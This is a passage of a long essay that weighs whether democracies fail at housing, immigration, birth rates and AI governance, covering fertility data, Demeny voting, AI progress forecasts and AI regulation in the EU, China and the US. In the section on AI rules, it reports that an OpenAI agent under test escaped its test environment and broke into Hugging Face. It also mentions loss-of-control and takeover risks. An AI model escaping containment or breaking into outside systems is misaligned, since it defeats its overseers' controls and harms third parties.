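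Canada used to be the best example of this. It selected many of its immigrants by skill, and in a 2010 survey that Clemens cites, only 17% of Canadians thought there were too many immigrants, compared with 59% of Britons. Then Canada let the number of foreign students and temporary workers grow rapidly during a housing shortage. In surveys by the Environics Institute, the share of Canadians who thought immigration was too high rose from 27% in 2022 to 58% in 2024, and the government cut its targets. This mostly supports Kustov, since Canadians turned against immigration when its benefits became less obvious. It also means public consent depends on competent government, including building enough homes.

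Kustov's approach would make immigration more popular, but it would forgo most of the gains that Clemens describes. Those gains go mainly to the migrants, and many of the people who would gain most are not the engineers and nurses whom voters welcome. Suppose that admitting one low-paid worker makes that worker $15,000 a year better off and costs existing residents $1,000 in total. Voters should support this if they care about a foreigner at least a fifteenth as much as about a fellow citizen, and oppose it otherwise, so two voters who know all the relevant facts could still disagree. Some voters also value a familiar culture, and economists cannot prove that they value it too much.

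Britain before 2024 is a good example of unresponsive government, and the belief in 2026 that immigration was still rising is a good example of ignorance. But the barriers Clemens objects to exist mostly because voters in rich countries want them, and better information would probably change those voters' views only somewhat. A critic who calls the barriers a failure has to argue that foreigners' interests should count for more than most voters think, which may well be true. But would-be migrants have no say in these decisions, and giving more power to the best-informed citizens of rich countries would not change that.

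## Birth rates

Unborn children have even less say in politics than would-be migrants, and some critics of democracy think this helps explain why people in rich countries have so few children. At current birth rates, most of these countries' populations will eventually shrink without immigration. Several governments call this an emergency, but hardly any have reversed it. Low birth rates are harder to call a failure than housing was, though, because people largely choose to have few children.

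### How low the rates are

The usual measure is the total fertility rate, which To Vima explains is the average number of children each woman would have in her lifetime if every age group kept that year's birth rate. Without migration, a population needs a rate of about 2.1, the replacement level, to avoid shrinking. The replacement level is above two because slightly more boys than girls are born and a few girls die before they can have children. The sex ratio in Hungary in 2025 was 37,150 boys to 34,850 girls, or 2.07 births for every girl born, according to 24.hu's *Demográfiai szakadékban távozik az Orbán-kormány* (2026).

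| Country | Total fertility rate, 2025 | Recent direction |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 0.80 | Up from 0.72 in 2023 |
| Singapore | 0.87 | Down from 1.24 a decade earlier |
| China | About 1.0 (2024) | Births fell 17% in 2025 |
| Italy | 1.14 | 1.13 in January to July 2026 |
| Japan | 1.14 | Down from 1.15 in 2024 |
| France | 1.56 | Down from 1.61 in 2024 |
| United States | 1.57 | Record low |

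China's rate is a United Nations estimate, the American rate is a Wall Street Journal calculation, and the rest are official. Births have fallen for 17 years in a row in Italy (The Straits Times, *Italy’s births set to sink to a record low in 2026*, 2026) and for ten in Japan (Nippon.com, *Baby Decline*). Even France, which long had one of the higher rates in Europe, had more deaths than births in 2025 for the first time since the Second World War (Anews, *France records more deaths than births in 2025*, 2026).

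The effect of a low fertility rate compounds over generations. If Singapore's rate stays at 0.87, every 100 residents will have 44 children and 19 grandchildren, its deputy prime minister told parliament, according to CNA's *Singapore's fertility rate drops to historic low of 0.87* (2026). By the same calculation, 100 residents at the American rate would have 79 children and 62 grandchildren.

The measure can understate family size when people are having children later. Suppose every woman has two children, but the average mother is a tenth of a year older each year. Ten years' worth of births are then spread over about eleven years, and the rate drops to 1.8 even though nobody has a smaller family. The economist Martha Bailey suggests in Michigan Public's *710,000 fewer babies were born last year in U.S* (2026) that American women may be delaying births. In South Korea, the average age of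 mothers rose by 0.2 years in 2025, so a rough correction would raise the rate from 0.8 to 1.0, still less than half the replacement level.

### Choice or failure

Some of the fall is good news. American women have fewer unintended pregnancies than they used to because they have more control over childbearing, as the epidemiologist Alison Gemmill points out in *US fertility rate dropped to another record low in 2025* (McPhillips, Wallace and Luhby, 2026). She advises against targeting the fertility rate itself. The economist Phillip Levine, quoted in *US fertility rates drop to record low in 2025 as births fall* (KSL, 2026), says that better jobs, more leisure options and more intensive parenting have made parenthood less attractive. A government isn't failing people by leaving them alone if they have fewer children because they prefer other things.

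But many people have fewer children than they say they want. The Straits Times' *South Korea's birthrate, the world's lowest, rises again* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which South Koreans' ideal number of children averaged 1.89. The Straits Times' *Italy's fertility rate falls to 80-year low* (2026) reports a calculation by Italy's statistics office that the country would have about 760,000 births a year, more than double the actual number, if all the women who wanted a child within three years had one.

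The Italian figure probably exaggerates the gap. It implies a fertility rate of about 2.4, which Italy has not had since the early 1970s, and some of the women may have meant that they wanted a child if other things in their lives worked out. Sigal Klipstein, a fertility doctor in Chicago, told McPhillips and colleagues that the largest group of her egg-freezing patients are those who have not found the right partner. No system of government can do much to help people find partners.

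South Korea's population would shrink even if everyone there had their ideal number of children. The economists Dean Spears and Michael Geruso argue in *After the Spike* (2025) that the world should worry about depopulation. They expect the global population to peak within decades and then fall for as long as the average birth rate stays below replacement. Fewer people would make fewer of the discoveries that benefit everyone, and smaller markets would support fewer specialised goods. Depopulation would do little for the climate, because emissions have to fall long before the population does. Spears and Geruso also think it is good in itself for more people to live good lives.

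If Spears and Geruso are right, free choices can add up to a bad result, because parents consider what a child means to them and not what the child will be worth to strangers. But they reject coercion and admit that nobody has shown how to bring birth rates back to replacement. That makes low fertility a poor test of democracy, because a government can be blamed for not looking for a solution but hardly for failing to adopt one that nobody has found.

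Machines might also do some of the missing workers' jobs, which would reduce the economic harm. In *Is super-ageing Singapore headed for population decline?*, Iau (2026) describes Singapore as considering a future of robots and immigrants.

### Why elected governments might neglect children

Critics who blame democracy for low birth rates give three main reasons. Older voters may prefer pensions to spending on children. A child born this year will also need schools and doctors for about two decades before paying much tax, so a government that raised the birth rate would bear the expense and leave the revenue to its successors. Finally, future children, who have the most at stake, cannot vote.

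The evidence on whether older people vote selfishly is mixed. In 1997 the economist James Poterba found that American states with more elderly residents spent less per child on schools, but Helen Ladd and Sheila Murray later found little sign of this when they compared counties. *Fertility and Welfare Under Demeny Voting* reports that rich countries spend less on public pensions where parents are a larger share of the population. But those countries probably have fewer pensioners, so the pattern would exist even if older voters were unselfish.

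The argument from exclusion is weaker here than for housing, because future children's parents can vote, and cheap childcare or a cash payment benefits those parents immediately. Politicians therefore have a selfish reason to offer them, and many do.

Pensions are better evidence for the critics, though the record is mixed. France raised its pension age from 62 to 64 in 2023, but its parliament suspended the change in late 2025. South Korea's parliament, however, agreed in 2025 to raise pension contributions from 9% to 13% of pay. Autocrats also seem wary of angering pensioners, since China left its pension age unchanged from the 1950s until 2025.

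### Votes for children

In 1986 the demographer Paul Demeny suggested giving children votes and letting their parents cast them. Under the usual version, each parent gets an extra half vote per child, so a couple with three children would have five votes instead of two. Washington Examiner's *Demeny Voting* says this is supposed to break a vicious circle in which fewer people have children, so fewer voters want policies that help parents, and raising children gets harder still.

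The columnist Ross Douthat supports the idea, and J. D. Vance endorsed it in 2021, before he became US vice-president. Campaigns in Japan and Germany failed, according to National Catholic Register's *Should Parents Vote on Behalf of Their Kids?*

The obvious objection to giving parents extra votes for their children is that it gives some adults more power than others. Supporters reply that the votes belong to the children and that parents cast them as trustees, as they do when making medical decisions. But a doctor can challenge a dangerous medical decision, whereas nobody can check whether a secret ballot served the child. Parents might also use the votes to support policies, such as university subsidies, that help the children they already have but do nothing to encourage more births.

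Giving every child a vote would have the least effect in the countries that most need it, because they have so few children. In Japan, people 65 or older make up about 34% of adults and about 29% of the whole population. If everyone voted, giving children the vote would therefore only reduce older people's share of the vote by about five percentage points.

A model in *Fertility and Welfare Under Demeny Voting* conditionally supports letting parents vote on behalf of their children. When fertility is low, counting children's votes leads to policies that leave some groups better off and none worse off. When fertility is high, the reverse is true. The result depends on whether there are too few workers per pensioner to finance pensions comfortably, or more than enough.

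### What governments have managed to change

Paying people to have children works, but not very well. The Institute for Family Studies, which favours such payments, reviewed 43 studies of cash incentives and concluded that they raise births. But a 2021 review by Janna Bergsvik, Agnes Fauske and Rannveig Hart found that the effects of cash tend to be temporary, while more childcare increases the number of children people eventually have. In one German study, making public childcare available to another 10% of young children raised births by about 3%.

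Cash payments to parents cost a lot per extra birth because most of the money goes to people who would have had a child anyway. Spain paid parents €2,500 per baby between 2007 and 2010, and the economists Libertad González and Sofia Trommlerová estimated that this raised births by 3%. For every 100 babies that parents would have had without the payment, the government therefore paid for 103, which cost €257,500, or about €86,000 per extra birth. Some of that money also helped families with new babies. But a 3% increase is far below the 84% that Italy would need to reach replacement level.

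Hungary has made the most famous attempt to raise birth rates. Between 2010 and 2026, Viktor Orbán's governments introduced large tax breaks for parents, loans that families did not have to repay if they had three children, and a lifetime exemption from income tax for mothers of four. The fertility rate rose from 1.25 in 2010 to about 1.6 in 2021. It then fell to 1.31 in 2025 (Mandiner, *Kijöttek a 2025-ös népesedési adatok*, 2026) and to an estimated 1.27 in the first half of 2026 (24.hu, *Két százalékkal kevesebb gyermek született az első félévben a tavalyihoz képest*, 2026).

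Balázs Hankó, then the minister responsible, claimed in Mandiner that family policy had produced at least 200,000 extra births. This assumes that the rate would otherwise have stayed at its 2010 level, which was unusually low. The Czech rate also rose between 2010 and 2021, from about 1.5 to 1.8, without a programme like Hungary's. Hankó blamed the later fall on the war in Ukraine and a shortage of women of childbearing age. The war is a plausible factor, since births fell even faster in several nearby countries. The shortage of women explains only part of the fall, because births per woman of childbearing age also fell in 2025, by 5.2%, compared with 7.1% for total births.

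Hungary has still done better than the European Union as a whole, where the fertility rate fell from 1.57 in 2010 to 1.34 in 2024, according to Swissinfo's *Italie*. The policies may well have helped somewhat. Hankó expected births to recover in 2026. *Births Fall 3.5% in Hungary as Natural Population Decline Slows* (Gaál, 2026) reports that births in October were about 3.5% lower than a year earlier.

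South Korea's recent figures are more hopeful. Its fertility rate reached 0.9 in the third quarter of 2026, and births in the first nine months were up 14.3% from a year earlier, according to The Korea Times' *Births in Korea jump 12.2% in September, fastest nine-month growth on record* (2026). A government committee credits its policies. In ABC Color's *Corea del Sur acumula dos años de alza en natalidad* (2026), statistics official Park Hyun-jung mainly credited a post-pandemic rise in marriages and said the recovery could not be tied directly to policy using the data. She also mentioned the growing number of women in their early thirties. That increases births but can't explain much of the rise in the fertility rate, which already adjusts for the number of women at each age.

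### Births without competitive elections

China has had more power over family size than any democracy, and mostly made the mistake of using it to lower the birth rate. From about 1980 it limited most urban couples to one child, enforcing the rule with fines and sometimes with forced abortions and sterilisations. Fertility fell below replacement in the early 1990s, but the government kept the policy until the end of 2015. It then allowed two children, and from 2021 three.

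China has allowed couples to have more children, but annual births still fell from 10.62 million in 2021 to 7.92 million in 2025, according to Global Times' *China records 7.92 million births in 2025 as birth rate declines* (2026). Business Today's *China records 7.92 million births and 11.31 million deaths in 2025* reports that the government introduced a subsidy in 2025 of 3,600 yuan (about $500) a year for each child under three. The subsidy is too recent to judge. Brookings' *More babies but less support for families* describes earlier one-off payments as largely unsuccessful in both China and democratic Japan.

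Singapore also spent years discouraging births, telling couples to stop at two until the 1980s, and has been trying to undo the effect ever since. The grants in the government's *Annex A Illustration of LFS Benefits* now add up to S$21,000 for a third or later child, on top of the ordinary baby bonus. These grants don't help couples who stop at one. A father in The Straits Times' *Singapore wants more babies. Will a radical reset reverse the fertility crunch?* had hoped for two children, but said he and his wife did not have the time to raise a second one well. Indranee Rajah, the minister in charge, told parliament that policy alone could not solve the problem.

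Romania tried to raise its birth rate by force. In October 1966, Nicolae Ceaușescu's government banned abortion for most women, when modern contraception was hard to get. The fertility rate nearly doubled, from 1.9 in 1966 to 3.7 in 1967. It then fell as women found illegal abortions, and by the early 1980s it was close to its old level. Roughly 10,000 women died from unsafe abortions before the ban ended in December 1989, and many unwanted children grew up in grim state orphanages. Maternal deaths fell by about half in the year after the ban ended.

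These comparisons count against step 2 of the case against democracy, the claim that democracy causes the failures. Birth rates are very low in South Korea and Italy, which have competitive elections, and in China and Singapore, which have few or none. The United States had more than 3.5 births per woman in the late 1950s, when it already elected its governments. Democracy could still lower births a little, but critics would need much better evidence to show this, because comparing a few countries with different incomes and cultures can't reveal a small effect. The unelected governments did act more forcefully, but in China and Romania this mainly let them do more harm and keep doing it for over twenty years.

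## Whether the same failures would recur with AI

Step 4 of the case against democracy is that whatever made elected governments fail at other problems will make them fail at AI too. Housing, immigration and birth rates suggested five possible causes: excluded parties, organised interests, weak rewards for prevention, veto points and mistaken beliefs. All five exist for AI, but some push policy in a different direction. AI also changes very quickly, and some mistakes with it may be permanent. These two problems mattered much less in the other cases.

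### Who has no vote, and who has a lobbyist

Victims' exclusion from the vote explains less here than it did for housing, because voters would be among the victims of a dangerous AI system and could want protection without caring about future generations. Suppose a safety rule cuts the chance of a disaster that kills all 340 million Americans by 0.1 percentage points. On average, it would save 340,000 lives. American agencies typically value preventing one death at more than $10 million, so the rule would be worth over $3.4 trillion to people alive today.

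Future people's lack of a vote matters more when a decision does little harm to today's voters. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI to force several decisions like this, such as who may claim resources in space and, if some AI systems turn out to deserve moral consideration, what rights to give digital beings. Those beings would also lack a vote.

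Several of the leading AI companies are American, and most of the people their products could harm or help are already excluded from decisions about them because they can't vote in the United States. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most capable models. Within hours the company had disabled both models for everyone, as Weyl, Evans and White recount in *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*.

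Organised interests fit the pattern Freeman described for immigration. A few companies stand to gain enormous sums by building AI quickly, while everyone shares the danger. But not all of them oppose regulation. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, promised substantial funding for a campaign to make safety testing compulsory. His company has a stake in the outcome, and large companies can usually afford compliance more easily than small ones.

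Other lobbies want more regulation for reasons that have little to do with catastrophe. Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, told the interviewer Rob Wiblin in September 2025 that screenwriters, therapists and teachers' unions would use AI rules to protect their jobs. He pointed to laws that already block AI mental health services. If he is right, a country could regulate AI heavily and still have very little protection from disasters.

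AI companies also control most of the evidence, an advantage that objectors to a block of flats never had. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said the information could help competitors, which may well be true, but the redactions leave legislators relying on METR's judgement.

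Voters' own interests are more encouraging. A homeowner may lose money when flats go up next door, but few voters lose much if a safety test delays a new model by a month. Polls suggest that the public is worried about AI and may want more restraint than governments supply. If so, the problem is a gap between public opinion and policy. Voters' interests could change as more people's savings come to depend on AI. Anthropic recently listed on the stock market (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026), and voters whose pensions hold AI shares may start to oppose rules that could lower their value, much as homeowners oppose new flats.

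### Little credit for prevention

The best-known evidence that voters undervalue prevention comes from natural disasters. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) combined data on disasters, federal spending and presidential election results in American counties between 1988 and 2004. The president's party did better where the government had spent more on relief after disasters, but not where the government had spent more on preparing for them.

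Healy and Malhotra also estimated that each $1 spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage. A president with $10 million to spend could therefore prevent about $150 million of damage and gain no votes, or wait for a disaster and gain some votes by spending the money on relief payments. The $15 estimate is probably imprecise, since a few huge disasters can dominate such estimates, but preparedness would still be a bargain if the true figure were $5.

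Later research gives a more favourable picture of voters. Michael Bechtel and Massimo Mannino found that opposition to preparedness spending came from missing or mistaken information about its advantages, not from a lack of experience with disasters (WashU, 2021). The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises a 2022 paper arguing that legislators underestimate public support for preparedness. These findings don't necessarily contradict Healy and Malhotra, who measured how people voted rather than what they supported, because a voter can favour flood defences without ever learning who funded them.

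Voters may find it even harder to reward politicians for preventing disasters with AI. Floods recur, so researchers can estimate how much damage a dollar spent on prevention avoids, but nobody can count the catastrophes that a safety test averted. But people who are already worried may give politicians credit for taking precautions, as they sometimes do with airport security. That gives politicians a reason to act, though it favours visible precautions even when others would work better.

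### Gridlock and misplaced worry

Gridlock leaves the default in place, so veto points have nearly the opposite effect on AI from the one they have on housing. Veto points can block new flats because builders usually need permission. AI companies can mostly proceed unless a law stops them, so AI development continues when a decision stalls.

Amodei's proposal would partly change the default. Outside experts would test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could then block a model that failed. This would give some people a power to block AI like the one neighbours have to block flats, and people can misuse such a power, as they have in housing. Amodei wants to limit it to those four dangers and add protections against political favouritism.

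The order to Anthropic shows that the executive can avoid many of the veto points that hold up Congress. That lets the government act faster, but it also means fewer people can stop a bad order.

Mistaken beliefs are harder to identify for AI than for the economy. Caplan could compare the public's economic beliefs with a consensus among economists, but AI experts disagree about how fast AI is improving and whether it could escape human control. Voters might still direct their worry at the wrong target. Amodei thinks public hostility to data centres is largely an outlet for broader economic anxiety. A government could satisfy many angry voters by blocking a data centre without testing any AI models.

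### Six doublings in a term

Amodei argues that in the several years Congress can take to act, AI can go from an amusing toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He compares politics to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello to another tree. AI makes the complaint that democracy is too slow much more serious.

MacAskill and Moorhouse give a longer version of the argument:

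1. The cost of running an AI model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, and the computing power available to run models grows about 2.5-fold. Together, these allow 25 times as much AI research effort each year.
2. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year.
3. Once AI contributes about as much research as humans do, total research effort will therefore start growing far faster than it ever has.
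4. This would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years, though more slowly in fields that depend on expensive experiments.

"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" imagines the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into a decade. The first atomic bomb would fall on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project began, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum over Cuba. People would still think at the same speed and elections would be just as far apart, so a four-year term would contain forty years of technological change.

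That is a forecast, but AI is already progressing quickly compared with a term of office. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for the software tasks the model can complete 50% of the time. If the horizon doubles every four months, it doubles six times during a two-year term in the US House of Representatives, a 64-fold increase. Members who took their seats when AI could manage a one-hour task would leave when it could manage a 64-hour one, more than a week and a half of full-time work.

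The result is very sensitive to the doubling time. METR (2026) estimated three, depending on where the trend starts:

| Period | Doubling time | Doublings in two years | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.7 | 13 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 5.6 | 48 times |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 8.2 | 300 times |

A doubling time of four months is close to the middle estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling times changed by less than 10%. The horizons themselves were less certain, and could plausibly be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

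The meaning of a 64-fold increase is less clear. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. So a 64-fold increase in task length does not mean a 64-fold increase in ability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also warns that its tasks are tidier than real work and its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

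Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the benchmarks are badly misleading. He found that the real tasks AI completes 80% of the time are about 9 minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. Projections from benchmarks were 41 and 33 times as long. If real task lengths doubled every four months, as benchmark task lengths do, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of only about 20 months, but Naam argues that real task lengths are growing more slowly and the gap is widening.

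OpenAI's data on this are mixed. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's agents completed 23% of research tasks lasting two to four hours in March, and 35% of tasks lasting four to eight hours in October. The agents did better on tasks twice as long, so at these low success rates, the length of task they could handle was doubling in less than seven months. The success rate that matters depends on the danger. An employer may need a system that nearly always works, but a criminal using AI to break into computers can tolerate failure nine times out of ten.

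There are also signs that progress is speeding up. Anthropic's models have improved on benchmarks 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a range of uncertainty from 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR thinks that AI itself caused most of the acceleration. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of it. The redactions make it hard for outsiders to tell who is right. If METR is, each model will arrive sooner than the last, leaving less time to check that it is safe before it helps to build its successor, as Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

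### Mistakes that voters cannot undo

In 1980, the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma that now carries his name. Early in a technology's life, governments can easily change its course but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and customers depend on it, and changing course is difficult and expensive.

Amodei, for example, says that in 2023 and 2024 he thought detailed AI laws would probably miss the most important risks, so Anthropic supported laws requiring companies to disclose their safety procedures instead. By June 2026 he thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules, and he feared that governments' early steps were already at least a year behind.

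Faster progress leaves less time between learning about a danger and losing the chance to control it. Suppose a danger becomes obvious when AI reaches some time horizon and uncontrollable when the horizon is 64 times as long. With METR's slowest doubling time, a government would have a little over three years to respond. With a doubling time of four months it would have two years, and with the fastest about eighteen months. A legislature that needed three years to pass a law would succeed only in the slowest case. The factor of 64 is hypothetical, but faster doubling would shorten the response time in the same proportions whatever the factor.

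Some errors would be impossible to correct. Popper's argument for elections depends on a country surviving a bad government well enough to vote it out. Auckland could build the homes in 2020 that it had failed to build in 2000. But nobody can take back an engineered virus after its release, and voters may be unable to remove a leader who commands an army of obedient machines.

Judging governments by results works badly for small risks of irreversible disaster. If each new model carries a 2% chance of such a disaster and a government allows ten of them, the total chance is about 18%. Yet there is an 83% chance that the first nine cause no disaster, and voters would then have good reason to reward the government for cheap and useful products. They would see that its policy was bad only after a disaster that could not be undone.

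Much therefore depends on whether small disasters come before large ones. Some evidence suggests they might, and that people would learn from them, although it concerns error correction by a company, not a government. OpenAI reports that documented work on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, growing faster after a July incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face.

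Others expect the first serious error to be enormous. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, thinks there is a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or someone will overthrow the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls his timeline an outlier and reports that most people who share his fears expect it to take a few more years.

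### Reasons to wait

Ball told Wiblin that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive," in that the public has an impulse and the government responds to it, so he doesn't consider slowness a defect. He puts the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80–90%, but thinks nobody yet knows enough about the technology to govern it. For example, AI systems might learn on the job by storing more text or by continually rewriting their own internal settings, and these two methods would need completely different rules.

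His main worry is that early rules are hard to undo. Regulation aimed at rogue AI might crush open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, and leave a few giant companies with too much power. So irreversibility is also a reason not to act too soon. This is a fair point. American suburbs, for example, still have housing restrictions they adopted decades ago for reasons that no longer apply. But a legislature can repeal a bad law, even if it takes years, while after some AI disasters there would be no chance to try again.

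Ball makes exceptions for dangers that are already well defined, including biological and cyber threats, and for transparency rules and whistleblower protections. He also says government is best suited to handling catastrophic risks. In practice, he is closer to Amodei than his general principle suggests. He opposed a California AI safety bill in 2024 but supported its milder successor in 2025, partly because newer models had impressed him.

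In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that society does not have to change as fast as AI does. They distinguish what AI can do from how quickly people put it to use. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign the buildings and reorganise the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similarly gradual pace, which would give ordinary institutions time to adapt. They favour making society more resilient to harm over trying to stop powerful systems from spreading.

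Recent tests of judgement partly support them. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues asked models to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, and models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments, Newsroom America reports. Kapoor was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

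The argument that adoption will be slow is strong for jobs, since most employers will take years to reorganise, but weaker for dangers that need only a few users. AI companies are adopting AI extremely fast. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, up 62% in one month. A few criminals wouldn't have to wait for the rest of the economy to adopt AI either. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that defenders can use the same tools. This is a good answer for software, where AI can help find and fix flaws, but it is less convincing for a new disease, because vaccines still take time to test and manufacture.

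Democracies can also move much faster than usual in emergencies. In May 1940, the British Parliament took one day to give the government sweeping powers over people and property. In March 2020, Congress passed a relief package worth about $2 trillion within two weeks of the president declaring a national emergency. Weyl and his colleagues describe how, during the pandemic, Taiwan published live maps of where to find masks, using methods volunteer programmers had developed years earlier.

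These governments acted fast because the danger was already obvious. German armies were overrunning France, or hospitals were filling up with Covid patients. More than seven weeks passed between the first confirmed American case and the national emergency declaration. Speed also led to some terrible decisions, such as the imprisonment of Japanese Americans after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

The launch of Sputnik in 1957 is a more hopeful precedent. The Soviet satellite hurt nobody, but it alarmed Americans enough that their government created an agency for advanced research about four months later. An impressive demonstration might therefore be enough to make democracies act on AI. Amodei thinks that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with exceptional hacking abilities, has been such a demonstration, and he reports that policymakers are more willing to act. However, founding a research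 agency was easier than restraining a profitable industry would be.

### Evidence that would help

Hanania observes in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* that people who think AI is a normal technology often look at markets, while those who expect it to transform or destroy the world often listen to people in the industry. But share prices mostly reflect expected profits and are a poor guide to the risk of a disaster that would ruin everyone, and people who work on AI may overestimate its importance.

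Data from inside AI companies would be more useful. The case for ordinary institutions would get stronger if the length of real tasks that AI completes reliably kept falling behind benchmark results, and if models still couldn't design a useful evaluation a year or two from now. It would also get stronger if AI accidents stayed small at first and governments tightened the rules within months of each one.

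The opposite case would get stronger if AI research kept accelerating while spending and staff stayed level, or if companies began using new models before outside testers had finished examining the previous ones. The clearest political warning would be a serious, widely noticed accident followed by two years in which legislators argued and changed nothing.

Outsiders can't currently check several of these. OpenAI argues that the law should require AI companies to publish signs that AI is speeding up its own development. Naam, who thinks such acceleration is exaggerated, wants the same transparency, and Ball counts transparency rules among the few worth adopting early.

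## How democracies have governed AI so far

In July 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was testing escaped its test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. By then, elected governments had been writing rules for AI for over five years. Their record is long enough to judge whether the rules were sensible, whether they matched what voters wanted, and how long they took to arrive.

### Europe's five years

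The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems by use, banning a few uses and regulating "high-risk" ones such as screening job applicants. In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which was harder to classify because it had many uses, from writing software to drafting rejection letters. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the EU scrambled to modify the Act to cover general-purpose models. Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, and the Act entered into force in August 2024.

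Its duties then took effect in stages. From August 2025, companies had to document their general-purpose models and, for the most powerful ones, assess and reduce serious risks. The Commission could not punish violations until 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to restrict a model's sale or fine its maker up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

There were also unplanned delays. A code of practice explaining the duties was due in May 2025 but came out in July, about three weeks before the duties took effect. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing many of the high-risk rules from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, partly because the technical standards weren't ready.

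The EU's AI Act took five years and three months to go from proposal to enforcement, which is very slow for AI, although the EU deliberately gave companies some of that time to prepare. The delay also happened to help, because a law passed within a year would have predated ChatGPT and been designed for a different kind of AI.

China moved much faster. It published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023 and brought them into force that August, less than nine months after ChatGPT's release. But the rules were largely about controlling speech. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, notes that the Chinese government can veto which AI products its citizens use and what those products may say. A ruling party has an obvious interest in controlling speech quickly, but it may not have the same interest in restraining its own AI industry. China put a general AI law on its legislative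 plan in 2023, then left it out of the 2025 plan.

### American states go first

In the United States, the states passed the first laws on catastrophic risks from AI. California's legislature approved a bill called SB 1047 in 2024, which would have made developers take precautions against catastrophe and exposed them to lawsuits if they didn't. The governor vetoed it. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes how later state bills put more emphasis on transparency and less on liability, partly because of that fight. Three of these milder bills became law:

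- California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers.
- New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. It has similar requirements but allows only 72 hours to report an incident.
- Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect in 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028.

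These laws give outsiders some of the information they have asked for, but they don't let a state stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. The penalties are also small. The RAISE Act applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2% of such a developer's revenue. The EU's maximum is 3% of revenue.

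The US federal government mostly tried to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill containing a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill, later said she hadn't known it contained the ban. The Senate removed the ban on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. That margin exaggerates the opposition, because Ted Cruz, the ban's main champion, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to fail.

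President Trump then tried to get a similar result without Congress. *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation* (Hendrix, 2025) describes an order of 11 December 2025 that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and directed officials to consider withholding some federal money from states that kept them. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act about a week later.

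### Licensing without a law

Federal policy changed after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking abilities, in April 2026. Trump's officials had dismissed national security risks from AI for months but then began to take them seriously, according to Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026). The White House drafted an order asking companies to share their most advanced models with the government for up to 90 days before release. According to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), it withdrew the draft on 21 May, reportedly because Trump feared it would hold American companies back against Chinese ones.

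Over the next two months, the government gained a large say over new models without any new law:

1. On 2 June, Trump signed a weaker order. Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the text, under which companies can volunteer to share a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other partners. The National Security Agency decides which models count, using a classified test. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing.
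2. On 12 June, the Commerce Department issued its order barring foreigners from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company disabled both for everyone because it could not check nationality in real time.
3. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. The administration reportedly approved a full launch on 8 July.
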